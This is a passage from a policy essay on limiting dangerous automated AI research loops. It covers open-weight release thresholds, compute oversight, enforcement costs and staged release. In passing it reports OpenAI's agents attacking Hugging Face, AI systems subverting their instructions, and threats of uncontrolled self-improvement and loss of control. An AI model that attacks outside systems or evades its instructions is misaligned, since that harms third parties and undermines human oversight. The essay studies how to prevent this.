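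Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked there for four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that to change, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His account is therefore better evidence of the pressure on the company than of anything it had done wrong.

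Two senior colleagues supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If several companies each believe they are more responsible than all their rivals, at most one of them is right.

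Anthropic's defence is that stepping aside would not stop the race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also accepted that progress had become too fast. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The rest of his plan requires companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, some of which would need government help to be legal. It then requires coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

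Within nine hours, the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the talk of slowing down was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. Two weeks before the endorsements, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. But OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, so laboratories do sometimes give up a release for safety.

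A frontier developer takes many more precautions than a typical hobbyist, but its loops are also far more powerful. If, without precautions, its loop would be 1,000 times as dangerous as a start-up's, and its precautions remove 99% of the danger, the loop is still ten times as dangerous. Armstrong made a related point in 2016. He thought large technology companies had more reason than small ones to worry about the curse, because they can give a product to a huge number of people at once and governments may find it hard to take a popular product away.

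Keeping weights private does not reduce this danger, because a developer can run its most powerful research loops without publishing a model. Someone who accepts worst-actor reasoning should therefore ask which actor is least careful among those with enough computing power to cause a catastrophe. At present, the actors with that much computing power are mainly frontier developers, with some open-weight developers and states close behind, so a rule that applied only to publication would miss most of them.

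The case against publishing weights would be stronger if the laboratories slowed down together, because people outside the agreement could soon catch up and then run the most advanced loops. Amodei sees a similar danger between countries, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The strongest open-weight developers are few enough to join an agreement, and several are Chinese, so including them would address part of both problems.

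## Limits on releasing weights and on computing power

A developer has to publish a model before anyone can download it, so the unilateralist's curse can arise first among developers and then among users.

### One release, many users

Suppose M developers have equally capable models, and each has a chance a of publishing when it would be better not to. N users then each have a chance p of starting a dangerous research loop. If all these decisions are independent, the chance that somebody starts one is

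P = [1 − (1 − a)^M] × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

Suppose a and p are both 2.3%, the chance that a well-meaning actor takes a step worth −2 in the earlier example. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 21%. If one does, at least one of 1,000 users is practically certain to start a dangerous loop, so P is also 21%. Cutting users to 100 lowers P only to 19%, while cutting developers to three instead lowers it to 6.7%.

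Rules about publishing weights are also easier to apply than rules about using them, because a regulator would deal with around ten companies instead of an unknown number of users. They take effect before release, which matters because a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish.

The advantage shrinks if the rules cover only some developers. Suppose six of the ten are as careful as before, while the other four accept more risk and each have a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is then 56%, and stopping all six careful developers lowers it only to 50%.

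National laws on releasing weights do not bind developers in other countries. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models in July 2026. An American law against releasing weights would not bind its developer, Moonshot. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* adds that companies in a regulated country could set up subsidiaries in an unregulated one.

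Weights can also get out without anyone deciding to publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within a week somebody had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A 10% chance of a leak or theft would raise the 6.7% in the example to 16%.

One company's release can also weaken another's limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is reasonable for each company separately, since a second release adds less danger than the first, but it lets the least cautious company set the standard for the rest.

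### AI research ability as a release threshold

A release threshold is a level of capability above which a developer would not publish a model's weights. The ability to do AI research is an obvious threshold, because a model without it cannot run much of an automated research loop. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the only sensible policy for open models was not to release any that could do AI research in the wild, and suggested stopping releases before models can copy themselves and adapt without help.

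OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a High threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 version defines both thresholds for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also have thresholds for AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, tests models for uncontrolled AI research, but its framework does not bind commercial developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

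Most of these definitions date from 2025, and some of the companies have revised their policies since.

| Developer | AI research ability that triggers action | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards before deployment, and at Critical during development |
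| Anthropic | Fitting two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | Doing all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Stronger security |
| Meta | None | Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk in the areas it covers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Uncontrolled AI research, one of seven tested risks | Warning levels and limits, as guidance |

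None of these frameworks explicitly makes AI research ability a reason to keep weights private, but they may have that effect indirectly. Users can strip most safeguards from a downloaded model, so a developer that needs effective safeguards at a High level could hardly publish the weights of a model at that level. It would also make little sense to protect weights from theft and then publish them. Still, a company under commercial pressure might decide that its own rules allow release.

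OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how a threshold can work in practice. OpenAI checked that the model fell below its High level in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. It then tested whether further training could make the model dangerous in the first two areas, but didn't run that test for self-improvement. The missing test was the most important one for a research loop, because users can improve a model's research skills after its release.

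The wording of thresholds also causes disputes. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman" research scientist or the safeguards that a Critical model would need. Outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking skills, but none had tested its capacity for self-improvement. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

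A similar argument arose over hacking after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a company and its critics cannot agree whether a real attack met a written threshold, they will probably find it harder to agree about research ability, which nobody can observe in a single event.

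A test score would be more precise, but it depends on how the tester runs the model. GLM-5.2 scored 29.5%, 34.3% and 39.0% on PostTrainBench in three set-ups. If a rule blocked the release of models that scored above 35%, it would have allowed the release of the same weights in the first two set-ups and blocked it in the third.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post proposed measuring only the computing power used for training and how well the model predicts text, because neither can change after release. This avoids the problem of later improvements. However, Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the newer Kimi K2.5 took less than a sixth of that. A limit on computing power low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover many older and weaker models.

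Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. They propose tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes on computing, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. A regulator could learn a good deal about OpenAI from these measures, but much less about what strangers could do with a model that nobody has published yet.

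### Why researchers disagree about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and most of the others were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

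In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automation would make every other risk worse. In 17, they feared that institutions would adapt too slowly. But researchers in 16 interviews also expressed doubts about explosive growth, so many of them were worried without being convinced that a runaway process would happen.

The researchers were divided over red lines, which Field and colleagues define as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw three difficulties:

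- **Definition.** One forecaster pointed out that a more concrete line is less closely connected to the danger people actually care about. A score on a coding test is easy to check, for example, but a model could pass it and still be unable to run a research programme.
- **Enforcement.** A researcher at a frontier developer thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". It is hard even to say what counts as self-improvement, since ordinary programming tools already make other software faster. Some interviewees thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
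- **Timing.** A line that comes too early blocks useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

A former frontier researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will stop some harmless projects, but everyone can see what it requires. That clarity matters more for publication than for most decisions, because even a supervisor with better judgement cannot correct a mistaken publication afterwards.

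Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked, and almost all supported some form of it. For example, they suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. A later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), recommended that CAISI run its own benchmark of how long a task AI can complete alone. Transparency suits companies that have records and staff to question. It could improve a decision about whether to publish, but it would reveal almost nothing about private loops after publication.

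Companies may keep some of the strongest models private for commercial reasons, even if no rule requires it. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The most common reason was that a company would not want to help its competitors. This reason applies less to a company that is behind, which may publish its weights to attract users.

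The study describes what its 25 participants thought and is not a representative survey of the field. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited declined or did not reply. Ten of the participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme.

### The case for open weights

The July 2026 joint letter defending open weights, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. According to Axios, the success of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Four days before the letter, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

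The signatories argue that open weights let universities and start-ups build on advanced models without training their own or paying what frontier developers charge. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers costs. The signatories add that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that a closed developer might miss or hide.

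The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban and want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

That standard works well when people can repair the damage and learn from it, but badly if a single attempt could irreversibly harm everyone, because the first demonstration might be the disaster. Critics of open weights, however, have sometimes expected trouble too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that sufficiently advanced open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, but he concedes that the level at which they become dangerous is higher than he expected.

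The signatories also list "self-improving models" among the benefits of open weights. They probably mean models that a company keeps adapting to its own work, not recursive self-improvement. A rule against dangerous research loops would have to distinguish the two, though both may involve an agent repeatedly training and testing a model.

In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety. He thinks wide access could favor attackers just as easily as defenders, especially in biology. He wants mandatory safety tests that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

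Mowshowitz disputes the comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read and repair source code, but much of this benefit does not carry over to a file of weights. Researchers could get most of what they need through deep access to a model's internal workings, without the developer putting the weights online. Such access would still risk a leak, and it would let the developer choose who examines the model.

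Much of the case for open weights is therefore about cost, competition and privacy, while the case against is about rare but very severe harm. Someone who thinks small loops will stay harmless has good reason to agree with the letter, but might reasonably change their mind if a model were released that could do the work of a good research team.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is much easier to control than weights because chips, unlike weights, can't be copied. At one byte per parameter, a model with 700 billion parameters takes up 700 gigabytes, so anyone can carry it on a portable drive. A thousand H100s fill many racks and draw roughly a megawatt of electricity.

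Chan and colleagues recommend more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research. Governments, operators and AI companies would agree in advance how to respond to an incident, and would develop ways to pause particular research workloads. Some tests would run on networks with no outside connection.

An operator knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can switch the chips off. It usually doesn't know whether the customer is running a chatbot, a drug simulation or a research loop. To find out, it would need information from the customer or a way to inspect the work. Chan and colleagues suggest the strictest reporting and auditing for companies at the frontier, or above some level of research ability, but they don't specify that level.

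Suppose data-centre operators had to report any customer who rented 500 or more H100s. A start-up that needed 1,000 could split them among three companies and stay below the limit at each. Splitting a large training run this way would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but small experiments can run separately. Oversight of data centres therefore works better if research needs frontier-scale experiments than if small ones are enough. A small actor's research loop is most likely to accelerate in the second case. Operators could pool their records to catch split orders, but this would reduce their customers' privacy.

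Any fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, work that takes 1,000 chips today will take 400 in a year and 64 in three years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

The United States already restricts access to some computing power, mainly for national security. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres outside China.

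The rule could slow the release of open-weight models. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that time grew from six months to a year, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six. This would add three months to the lag between open-weight models and the frontier, assuming that each new model was as close to the frontier at release as before and that no other developer released a comparable open-weight model in the meantime.

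But the rule restricts chips based on who the customer is, regardless of how they are used. It does not affect an American start-up running an unsupervised research loop, or anyone using weights that are already public. Chinese developers can still use domestic chips, and Amodei says smuggling of foreign chips is rampant. They can also train on the output of stronger models, which he thinks can bring them within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.

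| Measure | Actors it reaches | Actors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for publishing weights | Open-weight developers in countries that adopt it | Foreign developers, thieves, users of existing weights, private loops at frontier developers |
| Mandatory tests before release | Developers of the most capable models | Users who improve a model later |
| Oversight of large data centres | Frontier developers, open-weight developers, larger start-ups | Hobbyists, people with scattered or privately owned chips, secret state projects |
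| US rule of November 2026 | Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad | Everyone else, and Chinese companies with other chips |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users in an emergency. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out that it would not cover open weights, which cannot have a kill switch. Operators can still switch off the chips that run a model, so control over data centres is the nearest substitute.

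### The cost of enforcement

Around ten developers can publish a strong new model, but once one of them has done so, millions of people can possess it. This difference largely determines what enforcement would cost. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* considers the harder task, which is keeping nearly everyone from having such models at all. The author thinks this would require:

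1. Rules in every country. At a minimum, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia would have to cooperate.
2. Agreement within the lag between closed and open models, which is now about four months.
3. Protection against leaks, because the rules would fail if weights escaped from a company that had agreed not to publish.
4. Severe penalties for possession, and probably extreme surveillance to find offenders.

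The post compares this with existing bans. Decades of laws against piracy have not stopped people from sharing films and software, and images of child sexual abuse remain available in most countries despite heavy penalties and serious police work. A government that wanted to do much better quickly might need something like Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", in which the state watches everyone nearly all the time.

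The post does not endorse any of this. It describes such a system as oppressive and probably unrealistic for at least a decade unless a catastrophe comes first, and it calls for researchers to look for alternatives while there is time.

Mass surveillance would also work poorly, because most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Suppose one in 100,000 users of open models runs a dangerous loop, and a monitoring system correctly classifies 99% of users. Among a million users, it would flag about ten who run dangerous loops and roughly 10,000 who don't. If a regulator checked only 500 customers with very large clusters, the same error rate would produce about five false alarms, few enough for someone to visit each flagged customer.

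Less intrusive oversight costs money too. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own agents adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. A similar overhead would take up 200 of a start-up's 1,000 chips. A company might accept this overhead if its competitors had to do the same, but it would have a reason to cheat if they did not.

International limits require inspection as well as agreement. Field argues that it is possible to check whether a country has kept a promise to halt a training run, but that the equipment and methods do not yet exist at scale, and he wants governments to fund them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A shared standard would solve the problem of each company setting its own limits, provided that open-weight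 developers adopted it and someone could check compliance.

Mowshowitz thinks, contrary to supporters of open weights, that withholding a few models now would leave people freer later. He expects governments to respond with surveillance if developers publish models that let individuals cause disasters. His argument fails if those models are not that dangerous, because people would then lose access and gain nothing. Governments could also increase surveillance anyway, and citizens would then have weaker tools of their own.

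### Staged release and investment in defence

Developers can also release a model in stages instead of choosing between secrecy and immediate publication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers in which a model becomes more open only when there is credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks. One version might go like this:

1. The developer tests the model in an isolated environment.
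2. Its own staff use the model under close monitoring.
3. Customers use it through the developer's servers, and selected researchers examine its internal workings.
4. Organisations that provide essential services use it to repair their own weaknesses.
5. The developer publishes the weights if the earlier stages have revealed no serious danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and outside use that roughly match the first three stages. The developer can still withdraw the model at any of these stages, but the last stage is irreversible. It should therefore require the strongest evidence, including tests of what capabilities skilled outsiders could add through further training.

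Staged release preserves most of the benefits in the open letter, though they arrive later. It does less for people who want independence from the developer, since they have to wait for the final stage. It also works only if other developers with similar models wait as well. If developer i holds its weights back for dᵢ months, the public gets an equivalent model after

delay = min(d₁, d₂, …, d_M).

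If nine developers wait a year before releasing weights and the tenth waits two months, the delay is two months. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for such decisions in 2025. Meta had published its newest models without any public assessment under its own safety framework.

Investing in defence does not require such an agreement. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none at all. The money is also well spent if the feared research loop never appears, whereas a ban on a harmless model would have been a mistake. Staged release gives defenders an adaptation buffer, and better defences make the eventual release safer.

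For hacking and some biological threats, most of the money could reasonably go to defence. Defence helps less against a runaway research loop, where the main direct defence is to find the loop early and switch off its chips. That again requires somebody to know where large numbers of chips are and to have the authority to switch them off.
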